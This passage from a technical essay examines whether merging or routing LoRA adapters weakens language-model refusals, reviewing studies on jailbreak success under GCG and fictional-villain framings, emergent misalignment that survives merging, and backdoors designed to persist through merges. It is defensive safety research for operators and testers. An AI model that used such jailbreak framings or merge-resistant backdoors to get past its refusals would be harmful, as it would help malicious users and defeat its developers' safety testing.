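Mixing weights can also have surprising effects. The default method described in AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, a manual page for another adapter library, multiplies A and B separately by the mixing weight. If two adapters each have a weight of 0.5, each adapter's own product is therefore scaled by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half the intended strength. At a weight of −1, the two minus signs cancel, so an operator who tries to subtract an adapter's effect adds it instead. The library has a separate option that applies the negative sign only to B.

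Operators can check which kind of sum a method uses:

| Library | Methods that combine factors | Methods that combine products |
|---|---|---|
| PEFT | `linear`, `ties`, `dare_linear`, `dare_ties`, `magnitude_prune` | `svd`, methods ending in `_svd`, `cat` |
| AdapterHub | `linear` (default), `lora_linear_only_negate_b` | `lora_delta_w_svd` |

The PEFT entries follow Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, which states that `cat` gives the same output as loading both adapters at once. TIES keeps the changes whose sign has the larger total, but PEFT's plain `ties` method applies that rule to the entries of the factors A and B. Reversing every sign in both factors leaves their product unchanged, so the signs that TIES compares can be arbitrary.

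PEFT's default method, `svd`, combines products. But Hugging Face notes in the manual that `svd` does not work in two common 16-bit number formats. The manual's example loads a model in one of these formats and merges two adapters with `linear`, so an operator who copied it would be adding factors instead. Ludwig's *Multi-Adapter PEFT* describes a tool that calls the same PEFT function, and explains `linear` as a weighted sum of "LoRA weight deltas", which sounds like a sum of products even though `linear` adds factors.

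*LoRA Merging with SVD* reports that the cross terms degrade performance and that merging the products works better. *LoRI* likewise finds that concatenating the factors, which gives the exact sum of the products, reduces interference between tasks more than adding the factors does. Both results concern task performance. I expect refusals to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a guess, so avoiding factor addition altogether is safer.

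Li and colleagues deliberately train cross terms when they add a new adapter to an existing set. The new adapter can respond to inputs that the old ones detect, but it cannot trigger the old adapters' output changes. They describe the old skills as preserved by construction, but this is true only of the old adapters' own terms, because the new adapter still changes the layer's output and later layers act on that change. Their test for a successful addition therefore allowed old tasks to lose up to 2 points on average. With further training on data from all the tasks so far, the method beat the strongest of 14 alternatives in 24 of 32 sequences of additions.

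### Reasoning traces that return after merging

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often want to hide or suppress it. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) claims that merging adapters can bring this reasoning back after one adapter has suppressed it. This resembles a safety failure in which a merge restores a behaviour that training had removed.

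Zou trained two rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-14B, an open model. One learned from medical text, and the other learned to follow instructions from medical examples. He merged them as

W₀ + αΔ_medical + (1 − α)Δ_instruction

with α at six values from 0 to 1. He then counted the responses that contained signs of reasoning, such as special tags or the words "Step 1", including when the prompt forbade them. He reports that reasoning returned as the medical adapter's share increased, and that a second set of adapters showed the same trend.

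Zou's headline figure is a 3- to 15-fold increase in leaked reasoning compared with the instruction adapter alone. Zou calculates it at α = 1, where the instruction adapter's weight is 0, so it compares one adapter with the other and does not measure a merged model. The paper's tables include no rate for any mixture of the two adapters.

Even a clear rise in leakage along this scale would not establish an interaction. As α increases, the merge contains more of the adapter that may encourage reasoning and less of the one that suppresses it, so leakage could rise even if their effects were purely additive. To test for an interaction at α = 0.4, for example, Zou would need results for the base model, the medical adapter alone at 0.4, the instruction adapter alone at 0.6, and the two together.

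He proposes that the cause is a conflict in the last 6 to 10 layers. As evidence, he compared models' internal representations under prompts that allowed reasoning and prompts that forbade it. The representations were more than 98% similar in early layers by one standard measure and diverged in the final ones. A single direction accounted for much of the difference, and simple classifiers could predict reasoning markers from the late layers.

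He also reduced the component of a model's next-token scores along a direction associated with reasoning. In one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this cut violations of the "no reasoning" instruction from over 80% to under 35%. This is good evidence that the direction affects whether reasoning appears, but weaker evidence about where the behaviour starts, because the intervention comes after every layer has finished. These comparisons also appear to use models without the merged adapters, so they don't show that a merge causes the conflict.

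The most direct evidence about the adapters is more modest. Their weight changes were generally not closely aligned, though they were more aligned in later layers. The medical adapter's changes were larger. In a small trial, removing a conflicting direction before merging could improve accuracy or reduce leakage more than removing a random one. Zou also acknowledges that the training data may contain written-out reasoning, in which case the medical adapter might simply have learned to produce it.

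In one of his results without adapters, Qwen3-8B showed reasoning markers in 1% to 2% of responses when a prompt politely asked it not to show its reasoning, but in 64% to 72% when a stricter prompt named the forbidden tags. Changing the prompt caused this difference with the weights held fixed, so a configuration has to include the prompt format.

### Routing and shared state

An operator can avoid these weight interactions by using exactly one adapter for each request. Every request then runs on W₀ + Δ₁ or W₀ + Δ₂, and a tester has already examined both. This holds even when the server handles requests for different adapters at the same time.

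The guarantee covers the models that run, but it covers their behaviour only on requests included in the tests. Suppose a tester tried the code adapter only on requests about code. If the router mistakenly sends it a medical request, a tested model receives an untested kind of prompt. Each adapter therefore needs testing on every kind of request that could reach it, including those the router sends by mistake. There are few direct measurements to be found of how often routers choose the wrong adapter, or of refusal rates when they do.

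Blending adapters removes the guarantee. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects 20 adapters for each request and weights them by their apparent relevance. Since the weights depend on the request, almost every request can run on a different configuration, and no tester could cover them all in advance. *LoRA on the Go* argues that destructive interference is not a dominant effect, because irrelevant adapters get weights near zero and task performance stays stable across benchmarks. This is reassuring about skills, but the blend could still weaken refusals on a few requests without affecting a benchmark average.

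Switching adapters between tokens also creates new configurations, even if only one adapter is active at a time. A language model stores the keys and values for earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. If adapter 1 processes the prompt and adapter 2 continues from the same cache, the model compares queries computed with adapter 2 to keys computed with adapter 1, which neither single-adapter model does.

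In an extreme case, a query and a key might both be −1 under adapter 1 and both be 1 under adapter 2. The attention score is their product, so each adapter alone gives a score of 1, but adapter 2's query with adapter 1's stored key gives −1. As with the LoRA factors, this difference between the adapters affects the result only when their parts are combined.

Passing text between adapters is safer than passing a cache. If adapter 2 receives adapter 1's reply as text and recomputes everything from it, the running model is still W₀ + Δ₂. Tests of that model may not have included conversations partly written by another model, but a tester can add them.

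Some systems are designed to share cached computation. PEFT supports activated LoRA, in which the base model alone processes the early part of a prompt and an adapter switches on at a chosen sequence of tokens. Several such adapters can therefore reuse the base model's cache for everything before that point. A tester can reproduce this arrangement exactly by testing each adapter with the base model's cache. Hugging Face warns that base and adapted caches are ordinarily incompatible, and that the base model can no longer use a cache once an adapter has extended it.

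The switch can also fail. If the software splits the text into tokens differently than the operator expected, it may miss the activating sequence even though the right characters are there, and the adapter would stay off. If that adapter checks another model's answers, this could remove a safeguard without any visible error.

### Combining outputs instead of weights

Another option is to run each single-adapter model separately and combine their outputs, for example by averaging the probabilities that W₀ + Δ₁ and W₀ + Δ₂ assign to each possible next token. The weight changes are never added together, so there are no cross terms and no Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂. But the combined system can behave differently from either model, so it can still fail a safety test that both models pass.

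Suppose two models receive a harmful request, and each usually begins a refusal with a different word.

| First word of the reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "Sure" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If the software always picks the most likely word, both models start to refuse, but their average starts to comply. This happens because averaging splits the probability of refusing between two wordings, which leaves "Sure" as the most likely word. If the software instead picks words at random according to their probabilities, "Sure" has a 40% chance in both models and in their average.

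At each step, averaging cannot make a word more likely than it was under the model that gave it the highest probability. This limit doesn't extend to whole replies. Suppose model 1 always produces the first word of a harmful two-word reply but never the second, while model 2 never produces the first but would always continue with the second. Neither model produces the reply alone, but averaging them equally produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Routing each entire reply to one randomly chosen model, instead of averaging, would restore the limit.

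Evidence from image generation suggests that combining outputs can work well, depending on how the outputs are weighted. Foteinopoulou and colleagues compared methods for combining two to five adapters, scoring how well each image matched its text prompt. Merging the adapters' weights scored 33.7 with two adapters and 32.4 with five. Averaging the models' outputs equally scored 35.1 with two adapters but 32.6 with five, almost as low as merging. Their own method gives more weight in each part of the image to the adapters whose output differs most from the base model's, and its score rose from 35.2 with two adapters to 36.6 with five.

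So most of the advantage with five adapters came from the choice of weights, and keeping the models separate contributed little by itself. The same weighting rule could work poorly for safety, since an adapter that has lost its refusals may differ sharply from the base model on the requests it should refuse. Combining outputs also takes a lot of compute, because a system with five adapters has to run five models at every step.

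## What happens to safety when ordinary adapters are combined?

The arithmetic of weight changes shows that adapters can affect one another, and that small changes should usually do so weakly. But an operator needs measurements to know whether a clinical adapter and a code adapter, both trained in good faith, will weaken a model's refusals when they run together.

Adding one adapter to a base model shows what that adapter does by itself. Adapters can interact only once there is a second one, and adding more shows whether small interactions build up or cancel. Most of the available experiments add only one adapter. This includes some presented as studies of merging, because merging one skill into a base model just adds one weight change to it.

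*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) trained single LoRA adapters on harmless data and measured how safety changed. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SkillSafe-Bench, which tests models that have gained a skill through merging. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) merged fine-tuned models two at a time. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) merged a chat model with one specialist and then with two, and *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) merged five specialists at once.

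| Step | Combination | Configurations | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to one | One benign adapter on each of four models (Vishnubhotla and colleagues) | 16 pairings of model and task | Share of 1,840 harmful questions that drew a harmful reply | Above the base in 11, below it in 5 |
| Base to one | A mathematics adapter on three models (Ma, Shi and colleagues) | 60 merges | Static attack success rate, 400 requests | Below the base in all 40 merges on Qwen and Llama, above it in all 20 on Mistral |
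| Base to one | A mathematics adapter on three further models (Ma, Shi and colleagues) | 3 merges | The same | Up 6 points, up 2 points and unchanged |
| One to two | Pairs drawn from five task models, on six chat models (Zhe and colleagues) | 60 merges | Static attack success rate | Averages of 0% to 4% |
| One to two | A chat model with a mathematics model, a code model or both (Ma, Liu and colleagues) | 15 merges | Static attack success rate on two collections | Adding both was never worse than the worse single addition on one collection, but sometimes was on the other |
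| Two to many | Five specialists, one of them trained for safety (He and colleagues) | Eight bases, eight merging methods | Refusal tests, averaged with tests of skill | Does not isolate benign adapters |

### What one adapter does by itself

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used two Llama models and two Qwen models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights and already trained to follow instructions. They trained adapters on school mathematics, science problems with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, yes-or-no reading questions and Alpaca, a general set of instructions. For each model and task, they tried ranks of 16 and 64 and two choices of layers to adapt, training for five passes through the data. They then tested every model on 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, to assess the replies.

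On the four tasks with checkable answers, they reported results for the most accurate version of each adapter, the one a practitioner would probably deploy. The harm rate was higher than the base model's in 11 of the 16 pairings. Two of the increases, both with the multiple-choice adapter, were very large: from 27.0% to 48.7% on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, and from 6.8% to 35.8% on the 8-billion-weight one.

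Those two figures probably have little to do with safety. An adapter that has learned to answer with a single letter often answers harmful questions the same way, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe even though a single letter gives no harmful help. The rate rose in 9 of the other 14 pairings, and in 7 of those it rose by less than 2 points. The largest of these rises, from 9.4% to 17.1% on the smallest Llama model, came from the yes-or-no adapter, which may have the same problem.

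Three of the smaller Qwen model's four adapters made it safer, reducing its harm rate from 27.0% to between 5% and 14%. Safety also changed during training, generally worsening over the first two passes through the data and then partly recovering.

The choice of test questions could reverse a conclusion. The larger Llama model with a mathematics adapter looked safer than its base on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of questions selected for clearly harmful intent. So if a pair of adapters has a harm rate of 7% and the base has 5%, the difference could come from an interaction between the adapters, from one adapter's own effect, or from a change of questions or judge. Only results for each adapter alone on the same test can separate these explanations.

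### SkillSafe-Bench

Ma, Shi and colleagues built 120 merged models, one for each combination of three bases (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3), two donors, four merging methods and five mixing weights from 0.2 to 1.0. One donor was a rank-16 adapter they trained on mathematics problems. The other was an "uncensored" model, modified to remove its refusals, so only the 60 merges with the mathematics adapter are evidence about ordinary skills.

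Each merged model received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Two automated judges classified each reply, and an attack counted as successful only if both classified the reply as harmful. The researchers also labelled 100 replies by hand, and this rule matched their labels on 84 of them.

Merging lowered compliance on Qwen and Llama but raised it on Mistral. Qwen alone complied with 19.5% of the requests, and its 20 mathematics merges complied with 8.3% to 18.0%. Llama alone complied with 17.0%, and its merges with 6.0% to 8.3%. Mistral alone complied with 48.3%, and its merges with 50.0% to 66.5%.

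Attack success fell when the mathematics adapter was merged in, but Ma, Shi and colleagues conclude that this was mostly not because the models got better at refusing. Some HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, such as a passage from a book. HarmBench's official method compares the reply with the original and counts a violation only if the model has reproduced it. The researchers used their two judges instead. When they later rechecked a set of copyright replies, the judges had flagged 21% of them, while the official method flagged none. Much of the fall in attack success therefore came from the merged models giving fewer replies that the judges wrongly flagged. The safer reading is that the mathematics adapter did not raise the static rate on these two bases.

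Single-letter replies made some adapters look more dangerous than they were, while copyright requests made others look safer. The researchers found both scoring problems by rereading the replies.

The four merging methods gave nearly identical results, within 3.5 points of each other. Ma, Shi and colleagues infer that the effect comes from the weight change, not the merging method. That may be right, but their design could hardly have shown otherwise. TIES differs from a plain sum mainly in how it resolves conflicts between weight changes, and each merge here had only one. A linear average of a base and one fine-tuned model, with weights 1 − λ and λ, gives W₀ + λΔ, the same result as task arithmetic. The 60 merges are better understood as 15 experiments (three bases at five mixing weights), each repeated four times with slight variations.

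The researchers explain the split between bases by proposing that a strongly aligned model tolerates a benign merge, while a weakly aligned one loses safety from any merge. Mistral is their only weakly aligned base, so this explanation rests on a single case, and two of their other results count against it. Qwen2.5-14B complied with only 8% of the 400 requests on its own, but with 14% after they added a mathematics adapter. That is about 24 more requests, more than chance would usually produce. The smaller Qwen model's rate rose from 20% to 28% with an Alpaca adapter. With a code adapter it rose to 24%, a smaller change that could be noise.

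Each of these merges adds only one weight change to its base, so none of them measures an interaction between adapters. SkillSafe-Bench gives operators useful information about what to expect from a mathematics adapter, but not about what happens when a second adapter is added.

### Models that look equally safe until someone attacks them

The static results above come from asking each harmful question once, in plain words. Ma, Shi and colleagues say that almost all the evidence on the safety of merged models comes from such tests. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), for example, measures safety loss in models of up to 9 billion weights after training on four kinds of benign data. It uses direct harmful requests and no jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

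SkillSafe-Bench also includes an adaptive test, which attacks each of 50 randomly drawn requests with GCG. GCG appends a string of tokens to the request and uses the model's gradients to adjust that string step by step until the model is likely to start its reply with agreement. The table gives the static rate followed by the rate after 100 steps of GCG, on the same 50 requests.

| Mixing weight of the mathematics adapter | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
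|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base alone) | 24% / 48% | 20% / 22% | 50% / 50% |
| 0.2 | 24% / 38% | 8% / 6% | 54% / 58% |
| 0.6 | 10% / 28% | 6% / 12% | 64% / 54% |
| 1.0 | 12% / 36% | 4% / 10% | 58% / 56% |

With 50 requests per cell, many of the rates are uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction, but the contrast between Qwen and Llama is clear. At a mixing weight of 0.6, their static rates were 10% and 6%, too close for a tester to tell apart. Under attack, eight of the 50 requests went from failing to succeeding on the Qwen merge, and none went the other way. With 500 steps instead of 100, Qwen's rate reached 40% while Llama's stayed at 12%. The copyright problem does not explain the gap, because leaving those requests out widened the average gap for Qwen's mathematics merges from 17 points to 25.

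A cruder attack was more effective. The researchers put each request into six publicly known framings, including the unchanged request and a scene in which a fictional villain explains his method, and kept the reply that looked least like a refusal. Under this attack, Qwen's mathematics merges complied with 66% to 76% of the requests, and Llama's with 22% to 24%. The researchers also used these framings on three other base models, testing each alone and then with a mathematics adapter at a mixing weight of 0.6.

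| Base | Static, alone and with adapter | Six framings, alone and with adapter | GCG, alone and with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8%, 14% | 54%, 70% | 20%, 10% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12%, 14% | 16%, 14% | 28%, 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2%, 2% | 64%, 60% | 0%, 4% |

Gemma had the lowest static rate of the six bases but complied with most of the requests once they had a framing. GCG exposed almost none of this weakness. Phi-4-mini was the weakest of these three under GCG but the strongest under the framings. A good result against one attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another, and a tester who ran only GCG would have approved Gemma.

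Ma, Shi and colleagues had planned to report a uniform gap between static and adaptive rates if the average gap exceeded 15 points. The gap was about 20 points on Qwen, 3 on Llama and 1 on Mistral, so they openly changed their headline claim to "static safety does not predict adaptive robustness". The revised claim applies to low static rates, which give little information about adaptive robustness. A high static rate is still a bad sign, since Mistral failed both kinds of test.

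The six framings are also the same for every model, so strictly speaking they are a harder static test. On one Qwen merge, the villain framing alone succeeded on 74% of the requests, more than the 70% for all six together, because the rule for choosing among replies was imperfect. An operator with limited resources could find a lot of the hidden weakness by adding a few well-known framings to a fixed set of prompts, though an attacker who adapts to the model may still find more.

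The rows for the bases alone matter most for the question of composition, because they show that in most of these cases the adapter did not make the model less safe. Gemma complied with 64% of the framed requests without an adapter and 60% with one. The smaller Qwen model alone complied with 76%, at least as many as its mathematics merges. The possible exception is Qwen2.5-14B, where the rate rose from 54% to 70%, but that is a difference of eight requests out of 50, and chance could account for it. An operator who concluded that the combination was safe because W₀ and W₀ + Δ had both passed would have gone wrong at the first premise, since the base had passed only an easy test.

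### Merges between pretrained and instruction-tuned weights

A model's safety training is itself a change to its weights. If W₀ here denotes the pretrained model and Δ the change from all later training, then W₀ + Δ is the finished chat model, and W₀ + λΔ with λ below 1 is a chat model with diluted training. Some merges can dilute the training this way because they start from the pretrained weights and combine the chat model with other models, giving it a mixing weight that may be less than 1.

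In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tried to make chat models less overconfident by mixing the pretrained and instruction-tuned weights of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in nine proportions, from 10% to 90%. Many of the mixtures were both better calibrated and more accurate than the chat model. The researchers checked safety with ToxiGen, a test built from hateful statements about groups of people (higher scores are safer), and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer).

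They conclude that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", where the base model is the pretrained model. Their figures contradict this. On ToxiGen, pretrained Qwen scored 60.3, and all nine mixtures scored lower, between 57.8 and 59.3. On WMDP, all nine Gemma mixtures scored above the pretrained model's 56.2, by up to 2.6 points. Six of the nine Qwen mixtures also scored above the pretrained model's 60.8, by up to 1.7 points.

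These differences are small, and some may be noise. The WMDP rise may partly reflect better answers to test questions in general, since the Gemma mixtures also gained up to 1.9 points on a broad knowledge test. But the claim was that a merge could not be less safe, and merging weights does not guarantee that, because a model whose weights lie between those of two others need not behave in a way that falls between them.

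The claim rests on the argument that the pretrained weights are already public, so a merge adds no new risk to the world. This argument is about what an attacker can already obtain. It doesn't cover how the merged model behaves with its own users, or how much more useful it is than the pretrained model. Pretrained Gemma scored 19.4 on a test of following instructions, while the mixture with 90% instruction-tuned weights scored 76.2, almost level with the chat model's 77.1. A model that follows instructions well and has lost some of its safety training could help a malicious user more than a pretrained model that barely follows instructions.

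The 90% mixtures also show that a small dilution can remove much of a model's safety improvement. Gemma's ToxiGen score fell from 86.4 for the chat model to 58.2 at 90%, so removing a tenth of the training erased about two thirds of the improvement over the pretrained model. Qwen's score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, which erased all of its improvement. Gemma's instruction-following hardly changed, so a developer who tested only skills would have missed the drop in safety.

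I would not rely too heavily on the exact shape of this fall. Gemma scored 43.2 or 43.3 when pretrained and at every mixture up to 50%, which suggests that these models may have given the same answer to nearly every question. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Stacking benign adapters on a chat model also leaves its safety training at full strength, so the sweep applies mainly to merges that start from pretrained weights.

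### From one adapter to two

Zhe and colleagues report the most reassuring results for pairs. They fine-tuned six chat models, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families, on each of five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions, two of code and one of mathematics. For each chat model, they merged all ten possible pairs of the fine-tuned versions by task arithmetic, which gave 60 merged models in total. They then gave each merged model plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench, another public collection.

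The average attack success rate over the ten pairs was 0% for both Llama 2 models, 1% for Llama 3, 3% for Qwen, and 4% for DeepSeek and Gemma. (These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.0 for all six models.) The separate task models also had rates near zero, and exactly zero on Llama 2.

This comes closer than SkillSafe-Bench to measuring an interaction, because it covers the base model, the single task models and the pairs. On the Llama 2 models, all four terms of the interaction formula are 0, so the interaction in the attack success rate is also 0. This is good evidence that combining ordinary fine-tunes does not routinely destroy refusals. An operator who merges two mildly trained adapters into a well-aligned chat model has some reason to expect that it will still refuse blunt harmful requests.

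It is harder to judge how far the result extends. An average can hide a bad pair, since a rate of 4% over ten pairs could mean 40% for one and 0% for the other nine. Training also used a single pass through each dataset and a small step size, which would tend to keep the weight changes small. Larger changes can interact much more strongly, so adapters with heavier training could behave differently. Finally, the models that were combined appear to be full fine-tunes rather than adapters.

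The static test limits the conclusion even more. A rate that stays at 0% does not show how much the task models, alone or together, have reduced the base's refusal margin. Gemma-2-9B's rate was 2% on the static test but 60% under six well-known framings, so a good static result can miss a large weakness. Testing the same 60 merges with requests of graded difficulty, or recording how close each model came to complying, would be much more informative than asking another set of blunt questions.

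Ma, Liu and colleagues report a less reassuring case, in which they merged a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a mathematics model, with a code model, and then with both. On its own, the chat model complied with 21.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 18.7% of those in SORRY-Bench. The mathematics model complied with 42.0% and 50.6%, and the code model with 61.3% and 90.4%. The table below gives the merged models' compliance rates under five merging methods, with the HarmBench rate first in each cell and the SORRY-Bench rate second. The researchers designed the last method to protect safety.

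| Method | Chat and mathematics | Chat and code | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 26.5% / 28.9% | 38.0% / 31.1% | 32.0% / 38.4% |
| TIES | 35.8% / 37.1% | 45.0% / 46.4% | 41.3% / 46.4% |
| Model Stock | 36.0% / 39.6% | 17.3% / 12.7% | 23.3% / 17.8% |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 33.0% / 35.8% | 39.5% / 36.9% | 38.3% / 40.4% |
| LED-Merging | 21.0% / 11.3% | 14.8% / 10.2% | 20.8% / 10.4% |

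On HarmBench, the merge of all three models fell between the two smaller merges in safety under every method, as we might expect if the specialists' effects roughly average out. On SORRY-Bench, however, the merge of all three was less safe than either pair with both task arithmetic and Model Breadcrumbs. The merged models were the same in both tests, so whether adding a second specialist makes a merge less safe depends on which harmful requests the tester uses.

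We can't calculate the interaction from the first row, because the mixing weights may have differed between merges. If the effects on the HarmBench rate added, task arithmetic would give 26.5 + 38.0 − 21.5 = 43.0% for the merge of all three models. The actual rate was 32.0%, but the formula requires each weight change to have the same strength throughout. The researchers searched for the settings that worked best, so the code model may have had a smaller mixing weight in the larger merge. The chat model's own training may also have had a smaller weight, which would dilute its refusals whether or not the specialists interacted. Either of these changes, or an interaction between the specialists, could have contributed to the 11-point difference.

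The specialists are also a poor match for the operator's situation, because neither would pass a reasonable safety test alone. Their merges therefore can't show whether combining models that each pass produces one that also passes. The merges do show that a skill model with no malicious purpose can be a serious source of risk, but testing that model alone would reveal this.

### Three or more

He et al. merged larger sets of specialists than anyone else discussed here. They trained specialists in instruction-following, mathematics, several languages, code and safety, and merged all five on each of eight base models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Their tests included four collections of prompts for measuring refusals.

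This experiment can't answer the question about ordinary adapters because the fifth specialist was trained on safety data, including examples of harmful prompts. If a merged model refuses well, we cannot tell whether the other four specialists left its refusals intact or damaged them while the safety specialist made up the loss. The headline score can also obscure a loss of refusals, because it divides the merged model's result in each domain by the specialist's and averages the five ratios. A model that kept 90% of every specialist's performance would score 0.9, and so would one that kept everything in four domains but only half of the refusals.

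No study seems to have reported safety measurements for three or more benign adapters combined on a base model that already refuses harmful requests. Aharon and colleagues combined four public adapters but measured only skills. This is a serious gap, because small effects would have the most room to accumulate in larger sets. A refusal margin that holds with two adapters may not hold with five, so the near-zero rates for pairs don't fill the gap.

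A first experiment would be small. Three adapters on one base model make eight configurations: the base alone, the base with each adapter, the base with each pair, and the base with all three. Testing all eight at fixed mixing weights, with the same requests and judge, would separate each adapter's own effect from the effects of the pairs and show whether combining all three has effects that can't be predicted from the pairs.

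## Does a harmful or protective trait in one adapter survive combination?

Most of the adapters in these experiments had harmless purposes. An operator may also accidentally use an adapter with a harmful trait, perhaps one uploaded by a stranger, or deliberately add an adapter that strengthens refusals. In either case, the operator needs to know how much of the trait remains after combination.

An early paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024), found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, as summarised in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). Later work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what the other models contain and on the misaligned model's share of the merge.

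A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input switches on. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed averaging a backdoored text classifier with several other models to try to weaken the backdoor. But *BadMerging* (2024) describes a backdoor built to withstand different merging settings, so that one contributed model can compromise the whole merged model. Merging is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who expects it, though it might still work on harmful traits that arise by accident.

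### Harmful adapters with harmful and benign partners

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tested this with adapters that cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained only on bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions about boredom or marriage.

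They used four public LoRA adapters. Two had learned bad medical advice and two had learned risky financial advice, with one of each for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhou and Rodolà asked each model eight general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and eight matching questions from the adapter's own field. A judge model rated many sampled answers to each. They then merged each harmful adapter with a partner, using the formula

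Δ = (1 − λ)Δ_harmful + λΔ_partner

In the main experiments, they rescaled the partner to match the harmful adapter's size. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of the original harmful adapter's rate if the partner was benign, or of the weighted average of the two adapters' rates if the partner was also harmful.

| Partner's mixing weight λ | Qwen, harmful partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, harmful partner | Llama, benign partner |
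|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Merging two harmful adapters kept 83% to 96% of their shared misalignment at every setting, even though one was trained on medicine and the other on finance. Merging a harmful adapter equally with a benign one left about 1%. (For Llama, the paper gives 0% in its text and 1% in its table.)

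With a benign partner, the behaviour declines much faster than the harmful adapter's share of the mix. At λ = 0.4, the adapter still has 60% of its strength, but only 10% of the behaviour remains on Qwen. A threshold like the one in the refusal example would produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer when some internal score is above 0, the base model's score is −1.0, and each harmful adapter adds 1.6. One adapter at full strength gives a score of 0.6. At half strength, it gives −0.2, and the misalignment disappears. Two harmful adapters at half strength together add 1.6, which brings the score back to 0.6. The adapters' effects add exactly in this example, so the contrast between 95% and 1% doesn't require the adapters to interact.

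These results concern averaging, which weakens the harmful adapter as the partner's share grows. Zhou and Rodolà found the same pattern when they mixed in random weights and when they shrank the harmful adapter without adding a partner. That suggests the benign adapter's content often matters less than the harmful adapter's loss of strength. Stacking does not weaken the harmful adapter, so an operator who stacks it with a benign one should not expect the harm to fade.

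Some partner adapters reduce misalignment more than dilution alone would. When Zhou and Rodolà skipped the rescaling, an adapter for retrieval tasks removed nearly all the misalignment at a mixing weight of only 0.1, while a mathematics adapter had no such effect. Both would count as benign, so an operator could not tell from their labels which one was protective.

### Broad misalignment fades before narrow harm

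Merging with a benign adapter also weakened the narrow behaviour, the bad advice the harmful adapter had learned directly, but more slowly than it weakened the broad misalignment. For the medical adapter on Qwen, the merge at λ = 0.4 kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice. Across the four adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad behaviour survived significantly better in none. Most of the other six were at the ends of the range, where merging had barely weakened either behaviour or had removed both.

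This pattern is dangerous if a tester uses the broad behaviour as a warning sign. Suppose the original adapter gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and bad advice on 50% of medical ones (both rates are invented). After the merge, those rates would be 3% and 18.5%. The model could meet a 3% limit on general questions while still giving dangerous advice on almost one in five medical questions.

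The evidence for the ordering is fairly strong. It held with two other benign partners on Llama, and it never reversed when Zhou and Rodolà changed the judge's cut-offs for counting an answer as misaligned or coherent. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 90% of 62 sampled answers. The size of the gap varies, though. When they mixed random weights into the Qwen adapters (at λ = 0.25, according to the row labels), the medical adapter kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow harm. The financial adapter kept 87% and 88%, a gap of only one percentage point.

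Zhou and Rodolà attribute the ordering to redundancy, since the adapter seems to store the narrow behaviour in more places than the broad one. To test this, they deleted random entries from each adapter without adding a second adapter, and the narrow behaviour survived better in all 30 comparisons. A simpler explanation may also fit. If an adapter raises the score more on questions like those in its training data, the score on those questions starts further above the threshold. In the example above, an adapter that adds 2.5 on medical questions would still score 0.5 at 60% strength, while the general score would fall just below 0.

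Deleting an adapter's small entries is unlikely to remove its harmful behavior. Keeping only the largest quarter of the Qwen medical adapter's entries preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, whereas keeping a random quarter preserved neither. The merge method also affected how much harm survived. At λ = 0.1 on Qwen, a plain weighted sum kept 85% of the broad misalignment. TIES kept 48%, but it still left 66% of the narrow harm.

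Diluting the training data can hide misalignment in a similar way. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of bad and benign examples, rather than models with mixed weights. The models could look aligned on standard tests and still show broad misalignment when a prompt resembled the bad training data. In both cases, a tester needs to ask questions from the field that the harmful training covered. This is difficult for an operator who has only an adapter file and a vague description of its training data.

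### An ability that merging did not recreate

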